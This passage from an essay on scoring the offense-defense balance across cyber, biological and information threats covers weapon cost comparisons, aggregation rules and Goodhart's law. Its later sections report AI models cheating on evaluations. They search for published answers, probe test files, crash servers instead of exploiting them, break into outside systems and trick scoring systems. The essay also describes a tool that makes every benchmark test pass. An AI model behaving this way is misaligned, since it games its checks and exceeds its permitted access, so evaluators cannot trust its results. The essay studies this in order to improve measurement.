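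Lohn argues that defining a single offense-defense balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable" because people use the term for different outcomes. It can refer to the likelihood of war, spending, damage, the power to threaten others, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. For example, a small country that learns to threaten a large one's computers may gain influence over it while attacking it less often.

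Lohn sees the goal as pushing the balance toward defense, wherever it now stands. That is a good reason to track changes instead of arguing about who is ahead overall. But a government still has to find out whether its policies are shifting the balance, so it needs to choose an outcome and measure it.

### Dollars per square kilometer

Choosing one outcome to measure is much harder when a scorecard covers several domains. Cyberattacks happen constantly and people mostly count their harm in money, while pandemics are rare and their harm is counted in deaths. Damage to public information, such as from widespread, convincing fake news, has no agreed unit.

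One early attempt to compare weapons in a common unit used dollars per square kilometer. In 1969, a group of experts appearing before a United Nations panel reportedly estimated that causing civilian casualties in a large-scale attack would cost $2,000 per square kilometer with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. Jewish Virtual Library's *Terrorism* quotes this account from a 1987 book by Douglass and Livingstone, but an article from the Middle East Policy Council gives the nerve gas figure as $800.

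The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) has a more careful comparison. Its authors, fourteen experts from as many countries, compared what a single bomber could do to an unprotected population and kept the measures apart:

| | Nuclear | Nerve agent | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | Up to 300 km² | Up to 60 km² | Up to 100,000 km² |
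| Deaths | 90% | 50% | 25% without medical care |
| Delay before effects | Seconds | Minutes | Days |
| Damage to buildings | Destruction over 100 km² | None | None |
| Investment to build a substantial capability | $5–10 billion | $1–5 billion | $1–5 billion |

This table provides a check on the famous $1 figure. Dividing the investment by the area affected gives $10,000 to $50,000 per square kilometer for biological weapons, compared with about $17 million to $33 million for nuclear weapons and $17 million to $83 million for nerve agents. Biological weapons are still by far the cheapest, but nerve agents are no longer clearly cheaper than nuclear weapons.

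Counting the whole investment against one attack overstates the cost of that attack, since a country could attack more than once, and the experts note that it could make individual weapons without investing so much. But even a $1 billion investment would average $1 per square kilometer only if the country attacked a billion square kilometers, about twice the surface of the Earth. The $1 figure must therefore leave out nearly all the cost of research, factories and testing. The experts themselves wrote that chemical and biological weapons are "not a cheap substitute" for other kinds, because no army could rely on them alone.

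The area is uncertain too. In another example in the same report, one aircraft infects half the unprotected people over about 5,000 square kilometers, a twentieth of the area in the table. Some agents, though, would last longer in the air and spread further. Cities also have far more people per square kilometer than farmland.

For a scorecard, the most serious omission from cost per square kilometer is defense. In the experts' example, a surprise nerve gas attack on a town of 80,000 kills 20,000 people. With ideal preparation, including shelters and masks, it might kill no more than 2,000. The attacker's cost per death would be ten times as high, but the cost per square kilometer would be the same. The measure also leaves out how likely anyone is to use the weapon, whether an epidemic would spread beyond the target area, and whether the attack would achieve anything. For this last reason,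 the experts called comparing classes of weapons "a hazardous and often futile exercise".

Rough comparisons can still hold despite such problems if the differences are large enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) used the UN's areas and death rates to support the view that chemical weapons are militarily closer to conventional arms than to nuclear or biological ones. Even a twentyfold error wouldn't reverse the order of 60 and 100,000 square kilometers. Year-to-year changes in a scorecard are rarely that large.

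### Four rules, four verdicts

When domains differ, a scorecard can reach an overall verdict in at least four ways. It can convert all harm into money, or count only the chance of a catastrophe above some threshold. It can also rate the whole by its worst domain, or report each domain separately and claim progress only if none has become worse.

The following invented figures describe the whole world in two successive years. A panel rated the strength of defenses from 0 to 10.

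| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from cyberattacks | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| Chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people | 1% | 0.9% |
| Rating for cyber defenses | 6 | 5 |
| Rating for biological defenses | 4 | 5 |
| Rating for protection of public information | 3 | 3 |

Each rule gives a different result:

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to money, at $5 million per life | $700 billion | $750 billion | Worse |
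| Chance of an event that kills over a million | 1% | 0.9% | Better |
| Worst domain | 3 | 3 | No change |
| Profile | | One better, one worse, one the same | No claim of progress |

The money rule requires a dollar value for deaths, and economists usually use the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average. In the example, expected pandemic deaths fall from 100,000 to 90,000 a year. At $5 million per life, that reduction is worth $50 billion, which is less than the extra $100 billion of cyber losses. The verdict reverses if the value per life is above $10 million.

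This rule at least makes the exchange rate visible, so anyone who disagrees with the price can substitute another. But the price is estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it may not apply to a disaster that kills millions and disrupts whole societies. The rule also leaves out public information, which in effect sets its price at zero.

People who favor the catastrophe rule can reply that a society recovers from ordinary losses, even large ones, but might not recover from the worst disasters. On that view, no number of prevented frauds would make up for a higher chance of collapse. But the rule's verdict depends on a probability nobody can observe. Distinguishing a 1% yearly chance from a 0.9% one would take more than 100,000 years of records at each rate, so the figure has to come from models or expert judgment. The verdict also depends on the threshold, and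 the example would show no change if the threshold were 20 million deaths instead of one million.

Domains can also affect each other, which complicates all four rules. Lohn points out that cyberattacks can, in principle, lead to disasters in almost every other domain. If hackers disabled hospitals during the pandemic in the example, or false rumors kept people from getting treatment, the death toll might rise from 10 million to 12 million. Expected deaths in year 2 would then be 108,000, more than in year 1, even though the pandemic had become less likely. An analyst who scores each domain separately would still record an improvement in biology.

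The profile rule avoids exchange rates, but it seldom gives a verdict. If three domains were each equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the others, all three would improve in one year out of eight. With ten domains, all ten would improve in one year out of 1,024. Someone who wanted to prevent any claim of progress could divide the domains more finely. A tiny setback in one domain would also block the claim, however large the gains elsewhere, unless the scorecard set a minimum size for a change to count.

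### When the weakest point decides

The argument for the worst-domain rule is that attackers move to the weakest point. This argument works well for a single building, where a stronger front door doesn't help if burglars can use an open window. It often works within computer security too. If a ransomware gang can no longer log in to a company's systems with stolen passwords, it can look for unpatched software instead, so the company's safety from the gang depends on the gang's best remaining method.

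The argument requires an attacker who can switch and has a reason to. Lohn distinguishes six kinds of cyber attacker: governments, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. Most of them have no use for a pathogen. A ransomware gang wants payment and has spent years learning to break into networks. Releasing a disease would bring it no ransom, require completely different skills and possibly kill its own members. The strength of biological defenses therefore doesn't affect whether the gang chooses hacking.

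Terrorists or governments might be more willing to switch. Writers have long disagreed about how easily they could. The Jewish Virtual Library's survey cites Mullins, who thought almost anyone could use biological agents, and Mengel, who thought the work required knowledge of microbiology, pathology and even meteorology, and probably a group of three to five people. If AI supplied some of that knowledge, switching would become easier and the worst-domain rule would fit these attackers better. The UN experts' point that biological weapons come on top of a conventional arsenal suggests that many governments would add a new weapon without giving up the old one.

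No attacker chooses the target of a natural pandemic, so having weaker defenses in biology than in cyber doesn't make a new flu virus more likely to appear. The rule also depends on identifying the worst domain. The example used the panel's ratings for this, and it is hard to say why a 3 for public information is worse than a 4 for biology.

A more defensible version would apply the rule to each kind of attacker separately, using only the methods that attacker could and would use. For the ransomware gang, that means comparing what stolen passwords, unpatched software and deceptive emails would each cost and earn. The gang's options can all be measured in money, but the results for different attackers would still need combining.

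### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose that a government trusts neither the prices nor the ratings. It could ask for less and have experts in each domain merely rank the years from best to worst for defenders. With three years and three domains, the rankings might look like this:

| Domain | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Biological | 2025 | 2026 | 2024 |
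| Public information | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 |

A majority vote of the domains, the obvious way to combine them, gives inconsistent verdicts. The year 2024 was better than 2025 in two of the three domains, and 2025 was better than 2026 in two, but 2026 was also better than 2024 in two. Year-by-year comparisons would therefore show a decline in 2025 and another in 2026, while a comparison of 2024 with 2026 would show an improvement.

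The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem isn't peculiar to majority votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, he set four conditions for a rule that combines several rankings into one. Applied to domains and years, they are:

- The rule can handle any combination of rankings.
- If every domain ranks one year above another, so does the overall ranking.
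- No single domain always decides the result.
- The overall order of two years depends only on how the domains rank those two years.

With at least three years and two domains, no rule that always produces a complete and consistent ranking can meet all four conditions.

Awarding points for rank, for example, violates the last condition. Suppose 2024 ranks above 2025 in cyber and biology but below it in public information. With one point for each first place, 2024 wins by 2 to 1. Once 2026 ends, it ranks last in cyber and biology, and between 2025 and 2024 in public information. With two points for first place and one for second, 2024 and 2025 now tie at 4 points each, although nobody revised anything about either year. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies the theorem to AI benchmarks, warns of the same instability when people combine ranks and the set of models changes.

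Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a comparison of only two years. In that case, a majority vote across domains works if the number of domains is odd and none is tied between the two years. The vote still ignores the size of each change, which is a separate problem.

The rankings also don't have to form a cycle. If every domain either improves steadily or worsens steadily, a majority vote among three domains always gives a consistent order. *Beyond Arrow* describes this approach of considering only rankings with some regular structure, and cites a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that gives a sufficient condition for it to work. People would have to check whether threats follow such a pattern, and three domains over a few years would be little evidence.

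The condition against a single deciding domain is also easier to give up here than in politics, because a dictator is unfair to the other voters, while domains have no rights to violate. Someone who thinks pandemics matter more than all the other threats on the scorecard could let biology decide every comparison and use the other domains only to break ties. That rule is consistent, but most people would reject it if a minor gain in biology came with ruinous cyberattacks.

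According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen took the theorem to show more broadly that rankings alone carry too little information for good social decisions. Numerical ratings carry more, and *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) cites a 1976 proof by Ralph Keeney that averaging them satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. But, as with composite indices, the average makes sense only if a point means the same in every domain, so the government would again have to decide how large a cyber loss counts the same as a death.

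A scorecard could also accept an incomplete ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) does this for software that performs well on some criteria and badly on others, leaving some pairs unranked. The profile rule does the same for years. In the example with the cycle, no year is at least as good as another in all three domains, so the rule would leave 2024, 2025 and 2026 unranked and report which domains had improved.

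## How indicators change once they become targets

A government that publishes a scorecard will want the numbers to improve and may start rewarding people for improving them, which can raise the numbers without any gain in security. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials base their decisions on a social statistic, the more reason people have to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which are a fair sign of what pupils know until teachers start teaching to the test.

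*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for the collapse of the link between a goal and its measure when someone optimizes the measure. It describes four ways this can happen. People can select for luck, push a measure into a range where it no longer works, act on a mistaken idea of cause and effect, or face someone with different goals who manipulates the measure.

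### Selecting for luck

Suppose an office's score on a security audit, *M*, is its true level of security, *G*, plus luck, *X*:

*M* = *G* + *X*.

Assume that *G* and *X* are independent and follow normal curves with a mean of zero and the same variance, so that zero stands for an average office. If an office scores *m*, how good is it really? *G* and *X* have the same distribution and each counts once in the sum, so their expected values given the score must be equal. Those two values add up to *m*, so each is *m*/2. On average, half of an outstanding score is luck. If the variances differ, the expected true value is

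*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*X*)).

If a company audits 100 offices, and security and luck each contribute a standard deviation of 10 points to the scores, the top office will score about 35 points above average, but its actual security will be only about 18 points above average. It will probably score about 18 points above average at the next audit, and its managers may get the blame for the drop even though the office's security hasn't changed.

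Whether an employee passes a phishing test depends a lot on luck. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyzes a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center that sent over 19,500 employees one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In the first month, 9.7% clicked on the link, and by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, so about half of those who passed the first test failed a later one. Employees clicked on about 12% of the emails overall. If they had all been equally likely to click, about 64% would have clicked at least once and 6% at least three times. The actual figures were 56% and 9.8%, so some employees are more likely to click than others, but a single test isn't a reliable way to identify them.

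*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that luck is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because evaluators can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores, as in the formula above. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether luck belongs under Goodhart's law. That doubt is reasonable, since luck inflates the top scores even when nobody tries to influence them.

The top office in the example is still likely to be better than average. This can change when luck produces extreme values more often than true quality does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, true value falls as scores rise among the highest scores. Estimates of losses prevented may behave this way, because one imagined disaster can outweigh everything else in the estimate. A security program could then rank first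 only because someone greatly overestimated one disaster.

### When scores approach the limit

An indicator can work well in its usual range and fail near its limit. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 problems to test whether an AI system can fix real software bugs, a skill that defenders need. OpenAI used it to track progress until February 2026 and gives its reasons for stopping in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

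Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. In 82 of them (59.4%), the tests or the problem description were so flawed that even an excellent programmer would probably fail. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. A programmer who solved everything except those 82 problems would score 83.6%. The best AI score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

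Models can pass a flawed test if they remember the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A higher score mostly reflected better programming when models scored 40%, but close to 84% it could just as easily reflect a better memory of the answers.

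### Training and safety

A study of 7,089 organizations in Korea, which Ho and colleagues cite, found fewer incidents at those that spent more time on security training. But careful organizations probably train more and also patch faster, so the training itself could account for little of the difference. A government that rewarded hours of training because of this finding might therefore not reduce incidents much.

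The hospital trial supports this suspicion. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and trained employees saw the material whenever they clicked on a fake email. On average, their failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. The hospital also required a yearly security course. About 84% of employees were up to date with it, which would look like a widely adopted defense on a scorecard, but employees who had taken the course recently were no less likely to click.

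Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training didn't help and may have made people more likely to click. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of regular training, though it acknowledges that other causes may have contributed. I give more weight to the hospital trial because it compared trained and untrained employees who received the same emails, while a fall over time could come from easier emails. Ho and colleagues did find that employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but employees who finish training may be more careful anyway.

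### Manipulating the measure

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.82% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.80% clicked on one about vacation policy. A security team with a bonus for low click rates could cut the rate by 29 percentage points by switching from the vacation email to the password email, about 17 times the effect of training. Ho and colleagues don't suggest that the hospital did this, but a published click rate means little unless the emails stay equally difficult to spot.

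AI models can also raise a score in ways the test's designers didn't intend. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body where they work. In one test, models had to exploit known flaws in servers, but in 4.8% of the records, a model passed by crashing the server with a generic attack instead. Crashing a server does harm, but it takes much less skill than taking control of one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described its models as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but warned that later ones might learn to.

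### How often AI agents cheat on hacking tests

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 AI models web access and a set of 23 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench. They counted it as cheating if a model searched for published solutions or looked for the answer in the test system's files. They ran the test with no rule against cheating, with a standard rule, and with a severe rule that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

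| Instruction | Tasks with attempted cheating | Tasks passed | Tasks passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard rule | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe rule | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Without a rule, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, but subtracting those passes doesn't give the models' true ability either. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks under the standard rule, all without cheating, but without the rule it cheated on 11 of its 19 passes. Counting only the other 8 understates its ability by more than half, because it evidently could solve more tasks but often took a shortcut.

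CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its own Cybench records, a figure it describes as a lower bound. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, the comparable figure without a rule was 78 of 506 attempts, or 15.4%. The gap probably reflects differences in models, tools and instructions, as well as the experiment's broader definition of cheating.

A model can also give a correct answer without showing that it carried out a real attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the correct answers followed a demonstrated exploit. Counting only those answers lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the rankings considerably, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new order. Some answers without a demonstrated exploit were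 still legitimate. Of 127 answers that appeared only in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered 9.

Models may do better on old challenges than new ones partly because they remember the solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found that older models solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused collection but only 6.3% in live contests, though the live contests may also have been harder. With web search, an agent's success rate on the old collection rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In one case, the agent installed a software package that contained every answer and printed the one it needed.

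AISI found that all five models it checked cheated in its cyber evaluations, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one model that faced a task made impossible by a setup error and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' coordinated efforts to trick the test's scoring system.

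When a model cheats on a test, the result can be almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at 50% reliability. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

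### Attackers who change methods

Unlike teachers who teach to the test, defenders have opponents who benefit from weak defenses. Attackers can respond to a defense without having heard of the scorecard, because they use whichever method still works.

Suppose a break-in costs a criminal group $1,000 with a stolen password and $1,500 through unpatched software. A government then rewards companies for protecting logins, which raises the cost of using a stolen password to $10,000. An indicator of login security shows a tenfold improvement, but the group switches to unpatched software and pays only 50% more. Spending more on logins would keep improving the indicator while the cheapest attack still cost $1,500. If AI then cut the cost of attacking unpatched software to $300, attacks would be cheaper than before the government introduced the rewards.

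Displacement is rarely a complete loss for defenders, though. The group used passwords because they were the cheapest method, so switching raises its costs unless the alternatives have become cheaper. Healey and Jain count a shift from easy methods to harder ones as a sign that defenders are winning. In this example, defenders gain only the $500 difference between the group's best method and its next best.

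The Cybench experiment showed a similar shift on a small scale. As the rules became stricter, the models' cheating moved from web searches toward probing the test system, which the severe rule also forbade. Total cheating still fell by about three quarters, so most of it stopped rather than shifting to another method. Criminals would probably switch methods more often, because they need the income and nobody can stop them with an instruction. A scorecard can reveal displacement only if it includes at least one outcome that covers every method, such as the total number of break-ins.

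### Competing on cost per exploit

Converting indicators into a common unit doesn't remove the problem, because people can aim at the unit too. Imagine that AI laboratories compete to report the lowest cost per exploit, and that each attempt in the Cybench experiment cost $5. Without a rule against cheating, the 506 attempts would cost $2,530:

| | Cost per pass | Cost per pass without cheating |
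|---|---|---|
| All 22 models | $12 | $19 |
| GPT-5.4 | $11.50 | $57.50 |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly cheaper than average by the first measure but three times as expensive as average by the second, which counts only the 2 of its 10 passes that were free of cheating. A laboratory could also lower its measured cost by choosing easy targets or counting crashed servers as successes. A laboratory that wanted its model to look safe could instead raise the cost by testing a version that often refuses.

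What counts as cheating depends on what is being measured. Copying the answer to a puzzle doesn't help anyone break into a company. But if a flaw is already public, a sensible attacker would search the web for a working exploit, so a cost estimate that excludes searching would be too high.

The other common units can be manipulated too. A company that wants to report a low attacker success probability can give its penetration testers two days instead of two weeks, and one that wants to report a low loss can leave out the cost of staff time.

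### Remedies

Held-out tests use tasks that model developers haven't seen. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks but says they take a lot of resources. Live hacking contests take fewer resources to use as a source of tasks, and hundreds are held every year. Lee and colleagues connect all their AI agents to a contest through one team account and submit only the first correct answer to each challenge, so that the agents barely affect the other teams. New tasks prevent a model from using memorized answers, but not from attacking the test system. Evaluators can also estimate how much memorization contributes to scores, as Kassianik and colleagues did by asking questions about security logs without providing the logs.

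Secure test design deals with attacks on the scoring. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated system that looks for ways to cheat on benchmarks. It scored nearly perfectly on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench, for example, nine lines of code changed every test result to a pass. These results show that such cheating is possible, but they don't measure how often models do it. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated repairs reduced the share of tasks open to such cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%.

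Audits can catch much of what remains, but only if someone studies the full record of a test. Milner and colleagues tried a simple keyword check on the command that first revealed the answer. It flagged 28.2% of the answers that followed a real exploit and 29.0% of those that didn't, so it couldn't tell the two apart. Asking the models about their cheating doesn't work well either. AISI found that they described it as wrong less than half of the time, so it reviews records by hand before publishing its capability results. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites a tool that found 91.7% of the known flaws in one benchmark with full records and 83.3% without them.

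*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, combines several of these methods. It uses a hidden grader that runs separately from the agents, and AI reviewers read all 2,912 trials before people checked each finding. The audit reduced eight scores to zero and changed no model's rank. Cheating is therefore not inevitable in AI tests, although METR's experience suggests that an audit alone can't make a test's results reliable when a model has cheated heavily.

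Rotating indicators reduces the benefit of manipulating any one of them. If a government announces 20 indicators and picks 5 at random each year after the data is in, an organization that manipulates one of them benefits only one year in four on average. But rotation interrupts the trends that Healey and Jain rely on. Measuring the old and new indicators together for a year or two allows a comparison, and a few indicators can stay permanently if nobody is rewarded for them.

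The most useful remedy for a scorecard is probably to pair each measure of activity with a measure of outcome. A scorecard can report the number of patches installed alongside the share of machines still vulnerable to flaws that attackers are using. It can report the share of employees who complete training alongside their click rate on test phishing emails of constant difficulty, compared with an untrained group. Counting the employees who report suspicious emails also helps, since Lain and colleagues found that such reports let a large company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. People can manipulate outcome measures too, but it is harder to improve both numbers without improving security.

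### Is an imperfect indicator better than none?

Defenders of imperfect indicators can argue that an organization that measures nothing is likely to do even worse. This is true in the audit example, where the office with the top score is still about 18 points better than average, while an office picked at random would be no better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that a weaker link between measure and goal doesn't mean the overall outcome is worse than it would be without any optimization. The hospital could not have learned how little its training achieved without measuring it.

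This reply is less convincing when a reward draws effort away from more useful work. Suppose a security team could prevent 10 break-ins a year by spending all its time on serious flaws, or 2 by closing many easy repair tickets. With no target, it divides its time evenly and prevents 6. If its bonus depends on the number of tickets closed, it may do only the easy ones and prevent 2, a loss that counting the tickets without paying for them would not have caused.

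UC San Diego Health assured employees that their phishing results would not affect their employment, which left them little reason to manipulate the tests. A government that wants incentives as well as information could reward improvement on some indicators and collect others only for comparison. If the rewarded indicators improve while the others stay the same, people have probably been working to raise the numbers instead of improving security.
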